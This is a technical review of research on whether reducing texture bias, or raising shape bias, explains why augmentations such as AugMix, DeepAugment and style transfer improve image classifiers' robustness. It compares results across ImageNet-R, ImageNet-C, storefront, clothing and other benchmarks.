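Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network recognises shapes better, textures worse, or both. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured the two abilities separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They turned photographs of these objects into images that contained only the shape or only the texture.

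A network's score for an image is 1 divided by the rank it gives to the correct class. The score is 1 if the correct class ranks first among the 1,000 classes, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. The table gives average scores for ResNet-50.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Style transfer | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| AugMix | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 0.52 |
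| PRIME | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| PixMix | 0.66 | 0.60 |

AugMix and DeepAugment made the network better at recognising shapes, raising its shape score by about 0.15, and only slightly worse at recognising textures, lowering its texture score by about 0.05. AugMix matches style transfer on shape, which may be why the two methods bring similar gains on ImageNet-R.

PixMix is harder to reconcile with the idea that augmentation helps by weakening the use of texture. It lowered error on ImageNet-R by about 4 points without reducing the network's texture score, which was slightly above the standard network's, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

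These scores measure what a network can recognise when only one cue is present, so they don't show which cue it relies on when a photograph contains both. The shape images are also unfamiliar, like silhouettes and edge drawings, so a network that had only become more tolerant of unfamiliar images would score higher on them. PRIME gives some reason to suspect this, since it has by far the highest shape score in the table but makes as many errors on ImageNet-R as DeepAugment.

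## The same augmentations on storefronts, clothing and other photographs

If DeepAugment works by making networks rely less on texture, it should help less when photographs change in some other way. Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets of ordinary photographs, StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed. They say the shifts in these datasets don't change texture. Each dataset has its own training images, so they trained new networks on each, with and without the augmentations.

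### Storefronts in another country

StreetView StoreFronts consists of images of shop fronts that an object detector cropped from Google's street-level photographs. A network has to sort these images into 20 kinds of business, such as bakery, bank and car wash. The labels come from Google Maps listings, which machine-learning models and human annotators matched to the images. The 200,000 training images show businesses in the United States, Canada and Mexico, photographed in 2019 with a newer camera system. One test set matches these conditions. Four others each change one condition, with images from an older camera, from 2017, from 2018 or from France.

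| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary error | Old camera | 2017 | 2018 | France | Gap for France (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 56.7% | 29.5 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 29.5% | 57.4% | 28.9 |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 59.3% | 29.4 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 59.1% | 28.6 |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% | 55.4% | 28.8 |

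Changing the camera or the year hardly affects the error on storefront photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues could not find any consistent visible sign of either change in the images. On photographs from France, the error roughly doubles however the classifier was trained.

DeepAugment made the network worse on all of these test sets. Its gap for France is slightly smaller than the standard network's, but only because its ordinary error rose more (3.3 points) than its error in France (2.4 points). DeepAugment may have raised the error because shops often differ mainly in the words on their signs and other small details, which its distortions can destroy. AugMix lowered the error in France by 1.3 points. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because with about 10,000 test images, random sampling alone makes each figure uncertain by about a point.

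Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difficulty in France to different architecture and storefront designs. Building materials may differ too, in which case the shift also changes texture somewhat. A French wine merchant may also look little like an American liquor store, though both belong to the same class. And if the labels are less accurate in France, no training method can remove some of the error. The researchers could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentations on it, not larger networks or extra training data.

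### Clothing at other sizes and angles

DeepFashion Remixed rearranges the clothing dataset DeepFashion2 so that researchers can change one property of the photographs at a time. The 48,000 training images show medium-sized, partly hidden (occluded) garments from the side or back, without zoom. Eight further test sets change the size, amount of occlusion, viewpoint or zoom.

A photograph can contain several of the 13 types of garment, so the metric is mean average precision. For each type, the evaluation ranks all the test images by the network's score for that garment. Average precision is high when images that contain the garment rank above those that don't, and the metric is the mean over all types. In the next table, a perfect ranking would score 100.

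| Training | Ordinary score | Mean of eight shifts | Heavy occlusion | Garment not worn | Small garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 55.1 | 41.2 | 50.5 | 39.4 |
| Random erasure | 78.9 | 56.4 | 42.6 | 53.4 | 39.9 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 37.6 |
| DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 42.8 | 54.6 | 38.3 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 42.8 | 57.3 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 80.0 | 57.1 | 42.0 | 57.7 | 40.0 |

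DeepAugment raised the mean shifted score by 1.2 points and the ordinary score by 2.1, so the gap between them grew. The pattern was much the same for the other methods. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that nothing they tried improved the shifted scores much more than better ordinary performance would explain.

Garments that nobody is wearing are the one exception to the average. Style transfer raised their score by 7.9 points, three times its gain on ordinary images, and AugMix raised it by 6.8. These large gains are odd if augmentation helps only when texture changes, because a shirt on a hanger has the same fabric as a shirt on a person but hangs differently. However, augmentation may not explain much of the improvement, because the larger ResNet-152 gained 7.2 points without it.

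### ImageNet-A and its filter

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Its creators downloaded labelled images from Flickr and other sites and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues report accuracies of 2.2% for the standard ResNet-50, 3.5% with DeepAugment, 3.8% with AugMix, 3.9% with both and 2.0% with style transfer.

The filter makes these differences hard to interpret. The network that filtered the images must do badly on them, but another network can get some of them right just because it makes different mistakes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports an accuracy of 0.03% for the original ResNet-50 and 1.85% for another ResNet-50 that a different group trained without any special augmentation. Changing the network alone therefore raised accuracy by 1.82 points, more than DeepAugment's gain of 1.3.

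Taori and colleagues show another effect of the filter. Standard models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A more accurate network can therefore score much higher on ImageNet-A without any special robustness, as ResNet-152 did with 6.1%.

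Results on ImageNet-A show no sign that relying less on texture helps with difficult photographs. The best of the 48 networks in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reached 16.7% through an updated training recipe, and its shape bias was only 17%, lower than the standard network's 21%.

### Blurry photographs and artificial damage

DeepAugment does much better on artificially corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better, it reduced ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7 to 60.4. Combining it with AugMix reduced the error to 53.6, close to the 51.7 of a much larger network first trained on about a billion Instagram photographs.

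Artificial damage may be a poor guide to real photographs, so Hendrycks and colleagues collected Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They found the photographs by searching Flickr for each class name plus the word "blurry". The last column of the table gives ordinary error rates on this set, while the other columns use the AlexNet scale.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, all damage | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Real blurry photographs |
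|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 80 | 78 | 80 | 58.7% |
| Style transfer | 69.3 | 66 | 69 | 80 | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 67 | 59 | 64 | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49 | 65 | 76 | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 51.7% |

The methods that help most with artificial blur also help most with real blur, which supports using ImageNet-C as a stand-in for real blur. But the gains are smaller on real photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's four types of blur by 20 percentage points, from 65% to 45%, but lowered the error on real blurry photographs by only 7 points. DeepAugment alone lowered the error on the real photographs by 4.5 points, about as much as replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 did (4.4 points). With only 1,000 real photographs, differences of two or three points could be chance.

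### ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the dispute over synthetic tests

Taori and colleagues argued that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carries over to natural ones. Their evidence comes largely from ImageNetV2, a replication of ImageNet's validation set, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes. For each model with a robustness method or extra training data, they calculated effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts, on both synthetic and natural shifts. Effective robustness on artificially damaged images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and 0.06 with effective robustness on ObjectNet.

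Hendrycks and colleagues responded to an early version of this work by presenting ImageNet-R as a counterexample, since it consists of natural images and synthetic augmentations clearly improve accuracy on it. They also questioned ImageNetV2 as a test. Models lose 11 to 14 points on it, but other researchers estimated that the loss would be only 3.6 points after correcting for statistical biases in how its creators selected the images. If that estimate is right, a robustness method has little lost accuracy to recover on ImageNetV2.

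Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their tests. They confirmed the result, measuring an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and 11.2 points for a ResNeXt-101. The DeepAugment networks showed no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

Two ResNet-50s in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* make the contrast easy to see because they have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Different groups trained them.

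| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DeepAugment + AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.81% | 75.80% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.70% | 63.65% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.76% | 46.79% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.50% | 32.62% |

The augmentations add 11 points on renditions and 9 on sketches but nothing on the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2. DeepAugment alone looks slightly better on ImageNetV2, at 65.20%, but its ordinary accuracy is also higher, at 76.65%. A network trained only on stylised images does poorly on all photographs, which is reflected in its 48.61% on ImageNetV2, about 15 points below the standard network.

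*ImageNet-D* (2024) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make test pictures of objects. Networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or stylised images beat the standard network on ImageNet-C, but did about the same or worse on the generated pictures.

The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the opposing view as the claim that synthetic augmentation cannot help with natural shifts, and the ImageNet-R results disprove that claim. But their own results on storefronts and clothing support the weaker claim that such help is rare. Even for ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between models' robustness on the dataset and their robustness to artificial damage, though it rose to 0.76 when they left out adversarially trained models and those with extra training data.

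### Similarity between the augmentation and the test

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers a way to predict when an augmentation will help. In the opening experiment, the researchers trained each network on small photographs with one kind of alteration, then tested it on motion blur. Shifting, rotating and other geometric changes helped, while changes of colour did not. None of the training images had motion blur, but the researchers had overlaid altered copies of each photograph, and shifted copies look much like motion blur when overlaid.

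To measure this similarity, they first describe each alteration by its average effect on the features of a network trained without special augmentation:

f(t) = average over images x of [F(t(x)) − F(x)]

Here t is the alteration, such as a particular shift or a particular amount of blur, and F(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer for image x. They then measure how close an augmentation method ever comes to a type of damage:

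d = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

Here a ranges over a large sample of the alterations that the method can produce, and f̄(c) is the average of f over random examples of the damage. Because d is the minimum distance over that sample, a rare alteration can determine its value. If most of a method's alterations lie at a distance of 10 from motion blur, but one in a thousand lies at a distance of 1, the average distance is close to 10, while d is 1.

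Mintun and colleagues use the minimum because a network seems to need only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it.

They compared 512 augmentation methods, made from every combination of nine simple alterations, on 15 types of damage. For 12 of the 15 types, the rank correlation between the error and d, the distance between the augmentations and the damage, was above 0.6, so methods closer to the damage usually produced fewer errors. Brightness was one exception. The network that supplies the features never trains on the augmentations, so the distance doesn't simply measure how well they work.

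The results on ImageNet-C fit this account. AugMix, which blends shifted copies, beats DeepAugment on motion blur and zoom blur, while DeepAugment is far better on noise. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded ImageNet-C's types of damage from their augmentations to keep the test fair. Mintun and colleagues argue that excluding them is not enough if the augmentations still produce images that look similar to the damaged ones.

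They therefore built ImageNet-C-bar, a new set of damaged photographs. They designed 30 new types of damage, adjusted their strength so that the new set would be about as hard for a standard network as ImageNet-C, and kept the ten types that differed most from the old ones in f. They chose these ten before looking at how any of the augmentations performed. The table gives plain error rates, not rates on the AlexNet scale.

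| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On the new set, DeepAugment's advantage over standard training falls from 11.5 points to 6.7, and style transfer's falls from 5.7 to 1.9. Models that are robust mainly for other reasons, such as more training data, show no consistent loss, so the new set is not simply harder. The results also vary widely by type of damage. DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error by 31 points for one regular pattern of noise and by about 2 points for another type, inverse sparkles.

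DeepAugment keeps more than half of its advantage on image damage chosen to be unfamiliar. Part of its benefit evidently doesn't depend on its distortions closely resembling the damage, perhaps because they are so varied that some roughly resemble almost any kind of damage.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could also explain why the other two groups reached different conclusions about natural shifts. They did not test this, but some of Taori and colleagues' figures are consistent with it. Robustness to artificial damage correlated at 0.60 with robustness on frames from one set of videos, far higher than for ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. DeepAugment also gave effective robustness on such frames. Video frames often contain motion blur and compression, which ImageNet-C imitates.

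### Less reliance on texture, or augmentations that are too narrow

Hendrycks and colleagues leave open two explanations for the failure on French storefronts. Augmentation may mainly reduce texture bias, which is not the problem in France. Or the existing augmentations may be too narrow to cover a change such as a different style of building.

These explanations make different predictions. If augmentation works by reducing reliance on texture, it should help whenever the test images have unusual textures, even if the augmented photographs look nothing like them. If it works by teaching networks to ignore particular changes, it should help more the closer the augmented photographs are to the test images. DeepAugment, AugMix and style transfer mostly alter colours, surfaces and fine detail. They don't add views of a chair from behind, a bakery in a French building or a coat half hidden by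 a bag, so under the second explanation they would not help with such images, but new training images that showed these things would.

The failures on storefronts and clothing fit both explanations, so they do not show that augmentation helps on renditions by reducing reliance on texture.

Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, tested the effect of adding new viewpoints and backgrounds to the training data. They were concerned that ImageNet photographs link objects to their surroundings. For example, a ladle is usually shown in someone's hand. Style transfer and similar augmentations leave the hand in place. An image generator trained on ImageNet would also reproduce it, so they adjusted the generator's internal features to change the viewpoint or background. They applied the same range of changes to every class so that the viewpoint would not reveal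 the class.

ResNet-152 trained on both photographs and these generated pictures reached 39.3% accuracy on ObjectNet, over 9 points above the published benchmark, without losing accuracy on ImageNet or ImageNetV2. This supports the view that ordinary augmentations fail on such shifts because they are too narrow. The evidence would be stronger if the benchmark figure came from the same training set-up. Generated pictures also differ from photographs in more than viewpoint and background, so other differences may explain some of the gain.

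Random erasure deletes rectangles from the training photographs to imitate occlusion, but it raised the score for heavily hidden clothes by only 1.4 points. Style transfer, which hides nothing, raised it by 2.0, so an augmentation aimed at a particular shift will not necessarily work best on it. An empty rectangle may be too unlike a bag or an arm to teach the network much about real occlusion.

The differences between types of damage fit the similarity explanation better than the texture explanation. ResNet-50 does worse on motion blur and zoom blur when trained with DeepAugment than with AugMix. The texture explanation would suggest that DeepAugment should do better on every kind of blur, because blur removes fine texture and DeepAugment gives the network a higher shape bias.

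However, similarity may not be fully separate from texture, because Mintun and colleagues measure it with the features of a network trained on photographs, and such a network may represent textures in more detail than shapes. Two alterations could then count as similar mainly because they change texture in the same way. Nobody has yet used the measure to compare augmentations with cartoons, embroidery or the other styles in ImageNet-R, which would show whether the gains on renditions also increase with similarity.

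Adversarial training provides the best evidence against similarity as a complete explanation. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* includes a group of networks that differ only in how large the adversarial changes to their training images could be. With a limit of 1 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 40.96%, compared with 35.76% without the changes, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.81% to 72.04%. Changes this small are hardly visible and do not make a photograph look like a painting or a toy, but they raised the network's shape bias from 21% to 45%, as the texture explanation would predict. Much stronger changes raised shape bias further but eliminated the gain on ImageNet-R.

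## Whether raising shape bias is what improves accuracy

Adversarial training and DeepAugment both raise a network's shape bias and improve its accuracy on renditions. Relying more on shape may improve the accuracy, or the training may cause the two changes separately. DeepAugment, for example, changes an object's colours as well as its texture. The texture changes might raise shape bias, while the colour changes might help the network recognise renditions in unusual colours, such as a purple cartoon hippopotamus.

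The invented networks in this table show why a correlation can't decide between the two explanations. The last two columns give each network's accuracy on renditions under each one.

| Invented network | Shape bias | Causal chain | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Some augmentation | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Heavy augmentation | 40% | 44% | 44% |
| Other training that raises only shape bias | 40% | 44% | 36% |
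| Heavy augmentation, shape bias held at 20% | 20% | 36% | 44% |

Testing only the first three networks would show a perfect correlation under either explanation. The last two networks would score differently depending on which explanation is true. If both are partly true, these two would score between 36% and 44%.

### Edge maps and stylised images

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, built networks much like the last two, although they tested them on damaged photographs and not on renditions. Stylising a photograph makes its texture useless, but it also adds a great variety of colours and brushwork. To separate these effects, they used an edge detector to turn each training photograph into a black-and-white edge map, which removes the texture without adding any style. They then trained networks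 on six sets of images:

- ordinary photographs
- stylised photographs, as in Stylized-ImageNet
- edge maps
- stylised edge maps, which have the colours and brushwork of a painting
- edge maps first, then stylised photographs
- blends, each an equal mix of a photograph and its stylised edge map

The networks were ResNet-18s, which are smaller than ResNet-50, and the images came from 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the first also trained on ordinary photographs in a second stage. All six reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in that accuracy cannot explain the results below. The answers are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the last column averages over the 15 types of damage in ImageNet-C.

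| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blends | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The edge-map network gave four times as many shape answers as the photograph network but did slightly worse on damaged photographs. The network trained on blends did best on them, though it gave fewer than half as many shape answers as the edge-map network. All four networks that did better than the photograph network had trained on stylised images. Mummadi and colleagues therefore credit the variety of styles, especially when the images still resemble natural photographs, and call the increased shape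 bias "only a byproduct". Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

Part of this argument depends on how we measure the preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues count shape answers, and by that count the edge-map network has a stronger preference for shape than the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio, given in the table's shape-bias column, reverses that order. The two most important comparisons hold on either measure. The edge-map network has a stronger preference for shape than the photograph network but is no more robust, and the blends are the most robust with only a moderate preference for shape.

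A second test supports their ranking of the edge-map network. They cut photographs into a grid of 16 squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys global shape. The test used only photographs that all the networks had classified correctly when intact. Accuracy fell to 28% for the edge-map network and 36% for the one trained on stylised photographs, so the edge-map network apparently depended more on the overall arrangement of the image.

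Three other architectures showed much the same pattern. With ResNet-50, accuracy on damaged photographs was 58.0% after training on photographs, 52.2% with edge maps and 78.2% with stylised photographs.

These results are good evidence that a preference for shape doesn't by itself protect a network against noise and blur. They are weaker evidence about renditions, because noise and blur damage contours as well as textures, while many renditions keep the contours clear. Favouring shape could therefore help a lot with renditions even if it doesn't help at all with noise and blur.

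The nearest thing to a rendition in their experiments is an edge map of a validation photograph. The network trained on ordinary photographs recognised 18.5% of these, compared with 48.6% for the network trained on stylised photographs and 77.9% for the one trained on edge maps. The network trained on stylised photographs beat the first without ever having seen an edge map, but its gain could have come from either a preference for shape or a general tolerance of strange images.

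Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and froze everything except the numbers that scale and shift each channel in its normalisation layers. Adjusting these numbers on stylised images raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Adjusting them instead on blurred images raised its accuracy on such images from 43% to 77%. Ordinary training had evidently produced features useful for both tasks but given them little weight. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that texture-biased networks still encode shape.

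### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* instead looks for correlations across 48 existing networks. All are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so differences in architecture or outside data cannot explain the results. Fifteen come from a series on adversarial training, 12 were trained with augmentations, 10 used modern training recipes, 6 learned by comparing altered copies of images, 3 were trained on stylised images, one kept the random starting weights in its convolutions, and one is the original ResNet-50.

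Besides shape bias and the use of coarse and fine detail, the researchers measured each network's critical band, the range of detail sizes at which added noise stops it from recognising objects. They then compared each measure with average accuracy on four groups of tests:

- **Ordinary photographs** (ImageNet, the same images with corrected labels, and ImageNetV2): higher shape bias went with lower accuracy, and the correlation was strong.
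- **Damaged or difficult photographs** (ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A): shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy outside the adversarial series.
- **Changed depictions** (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet): outside the adversarial series, higher shape bias went with higher accuracy, and the correlation was moderate.
- **Adversarial attacks**: the best networks had a shape bias of around 50%, but all of them came from the adversarial series.

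Within the adversarial series, accuracy on changed depictions rose with shape bias up to about 50% and then fell. The researchers conclude that no single bias explains how well a network generalises. They think shape bias may help with changed depictions, because these lack the textures of ImageNet photographs, but they say their data can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect.

The moderate correlation is hard to apply to renditions because the researchers averaged the three test sets in the group. Across the 48 networks, accuracy ranges from 30% to 91% on Stylized-ImageNet but only from 30% to 47% on ImageNet-R. A network's average therefore depends heavily on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is useless by design. The researchers don't report separate correlations for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but they list every network's accuracy on each.

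| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Modern recipe (torchvision) | 17% | 80.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 passes | 33% | 74.6% | 37.1% | 25.5% |
| NoisyMix | 32% | 77.1% | 45.8% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial, changes up to 4 | 62% | 63.9% | 38.9% | 21.9% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% |

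MoCo v3, much like SimCLR, learns by comparing altered copies of images. It has almost the same shape bias as NoisyMix, but its accuracy on renditions is about 9 points lower. Its slightly lower ordinary accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The modern recipe gives a lower shape bias than standard training, yet it raises accuracy on renditions by more than 5 points. Much of that gain probably comes from its higher ordinary accuracy.

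Two networks can both favour shape on the cue-conflict images and still differ greatly in how well they recognise drawings. The networks in the last two rows of the table both strongly favour shape and have similar accuracy on ordinary images and ImageNet-R, but the one trained on stylised images is 8 points more accurate on sketches. The other was trained adversarially, which teaches a network to ignore small changes in pixel values and may make it less sensitive to thin pencil lines.

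The network trained only on stylised images also provides the strongest evidence here for the texture account. It has by far the highest shape bias of the 48 networks, and it beats the standard network by 4 points on renditions and 6 on sketches, even though it is 16 points worse on ordinary photographs. But its training images resemble paintings, so its gains could come from familiarity with such images rather than from a preference for shape.

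Shape-ResNet is more useful for answering that question, because its final round of training on ordinary images brought its shape bias back to about the standard level. This makes it similar to the last network in the invented table.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 41.6% | 29.7% |
| The same, then ordinary images alone (Shape-ResNet) | 38.9% | 26.9% |

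About half of the gain on both test sets remained after the extra shape bias was gone. If shape bias were the whole explanation, the entire gain should have disappeared. Longer training might explain some of the remaining gain, and the lost half could have depended on shape bias or on other things the network lost in the last stage.

Such correlations also depend on which networks a study includes. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) compares 624 ImageNet models and finds that those with a higher shape bias tend to be more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (a correlation of 0.45). Among the 48 ResNet-50s, however, models with a higher shape bias tend to be less accurate. If better architectures improve accuracy and shape bias separately, that could explain the positive correlation across all 624 models.

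### Thirty-nine augmentations

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) compared augmentations under more uniform conditions. They trained 40 ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, one with each of 39 augmentations and one with none. The augmentations included blur, noise, weather effects, rotations and colour changes. They tested each network on 17 sets of altered images in 16 broad categories. Five sets form a "style" group: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised photographs and cue-conflict images. The other 12 form a "noise" group.

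As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the style group and fell on the noise group. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that increasing shape bias is not a good way to make networks robust in general. But sketches are in the style group, so for renditions the result is more favourable to shape than their conclusion suggests.

Even that trend is partly circular, because the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias also belong to the style group. If shape counts as the correct answer for these images, which seems likely, a network that chooses shape more often automatically scores higher on one of the five sets. Separate results for the sketches would avoid this problem, but Golpayegani and colleagues report only group averages.

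The gains from some individual augmentations are also hard to explain through texture. Shifting training images sideways raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style group and from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise group. A sideways shift doesn't change the texture of an animal's fur, so the gains probably have another cause. Warping the images with a grid and then resizing them raised accuracy by almost 6 points on the noise group but by only 0.4 on the style group.

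The researchers may have measured ordinary accuracy on a single batch of images. The networks processed images in batches of 256, and every figure for ordinary accuracy in the paper's table, such as 89.06% or 94.92%, is a whole multiple of 1/256. A single batch would leave each figure uncertain by about 4 points, which makes it difficult to tell how much of an augmentation's benefit is effective robustness.

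### The same images with different labels

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, came closer to separating the two explanations on actual renditions. They used AdaIN to give one ImageNet photograph the texture of another, such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. They then trained networks on these images in three ways that differed only in the label. One network had to answer "chimpanzee", one had to answer "lemon", and the third had a mixed target:

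ỹ = γ · yₛ + (1 − γ) · yₜ

Here yₛ is the label of the photograph that supplies the shape, yₜ the label of the one that supplies the texture, and γ is 0.8. The third network should therefore give "chimpanzee" a probability of 80% and "lemon" 20%. All three networks also trained on ordinary photographs with their usual labels.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* provides the next table's measurements of these networks, including their shape bias. Li and colleagues report almost identical accuracies for them on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

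| Label on the mixed images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixed images (standard) | 21% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| Both | 26% | 76.9% | 40.8% | 28.4% |

The shape-labelled network gained more than 4 points on ImageNet-R, while the texture-labelled network gained only about half a point. If seeing oddly coloured, painterly images were enough to improve accuracy on renditions, the texture-labelled network should have improved more than it did. The difference is probably the best evidence that learning to use shape improves accuracy on renditions.

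The experiment rules out mere exposure to strange images as the explanation, but a more general tolerance of changed surfaces and colours could still have raised both shape bias and accuracy. Style transfer replaces an object's colours along with its texture, so a network trained to label the image by its shape ("chimpanzee") also learns to ignore unusual colours. A network trained to label it by its texture ("lemon") cannot learn this, because the colour is a clue to the right answer.

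The size of the change in shape bias is also puzzling. Shape labels raised it by only 7 points. Adversarial training with changes of up to 1 raised it by 24 points, but improved accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5 points, only slightly more than shape labels did, and accuracy on sketches by less than half a point. The rise from shape labels may have been small partly because Li and colleagues gave the network separate normalisation layers for ordinary and mixed images, and used only the layers for ordinary images in testing.

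The network with both labels shows that better accuracy on renditions doesn't require worse use of texture. On photographs of materials, it reached 75.8%, compared with 74.6% for the standard network and 73.3% for the shape-labelled network. This supports a modified version of the texture account, in which networks fail on renditions because they haven't learned to use shape well enough, not because they use texture too much.

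### A training schedule modelled on infant vision

Much larger increases in shape bias are possible without style transfer. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs that were blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless at first, then gradually became normal. The schedule follows measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, and each pass through the training data represents one to four months of life.

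The contrast step first splits an image into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It then deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the initial threshold and how quickly it falls. If β is 0.0001 and λ is 100, the network at birth, when C is 0, receives only patterns at least one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest one. At 200 months, when C is 0.9, the threshold has fallen to one two-hundred-thousandth, so the network also receives much fainter patterns.

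Lu and colleagues tested three versions of the schedule on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger one raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the strongest reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. These figures are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they are not exactly comparable with the others here. The schedule also raised shape bias when they trained on ImageNet.

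Most of the effect came from contrast. In one comparison, the full schedule gave a shape bias of 85%, the contrast step alone gave 73%, and blur alone gave 41%. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture.

The networks were also about twice as accurate as ordinarily trained ones on photographs with severe noise, blur or bad weather, and versions with a higher shape bias were usually more robust. This link seems to contradict Mummadi and colleagues, but shape bias and robustness could have a common cause. A network that trains on blurred and faint images learns to classify without fine detail, which could increase both.

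Lu and colleagues report no results on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Their closest test is IllusionBench, whose pictures each hide the shape of an object, such as a teapot, in a scene, such as a forest or a market. The standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, a network trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and the network with the strongest schedule in 36.2%. This is good evidence that the schedule improves the use of global shape. But a drawing of a teapot doesn't usually include a scene that the network could identify instead, so the gain on renditions could be much smaller.

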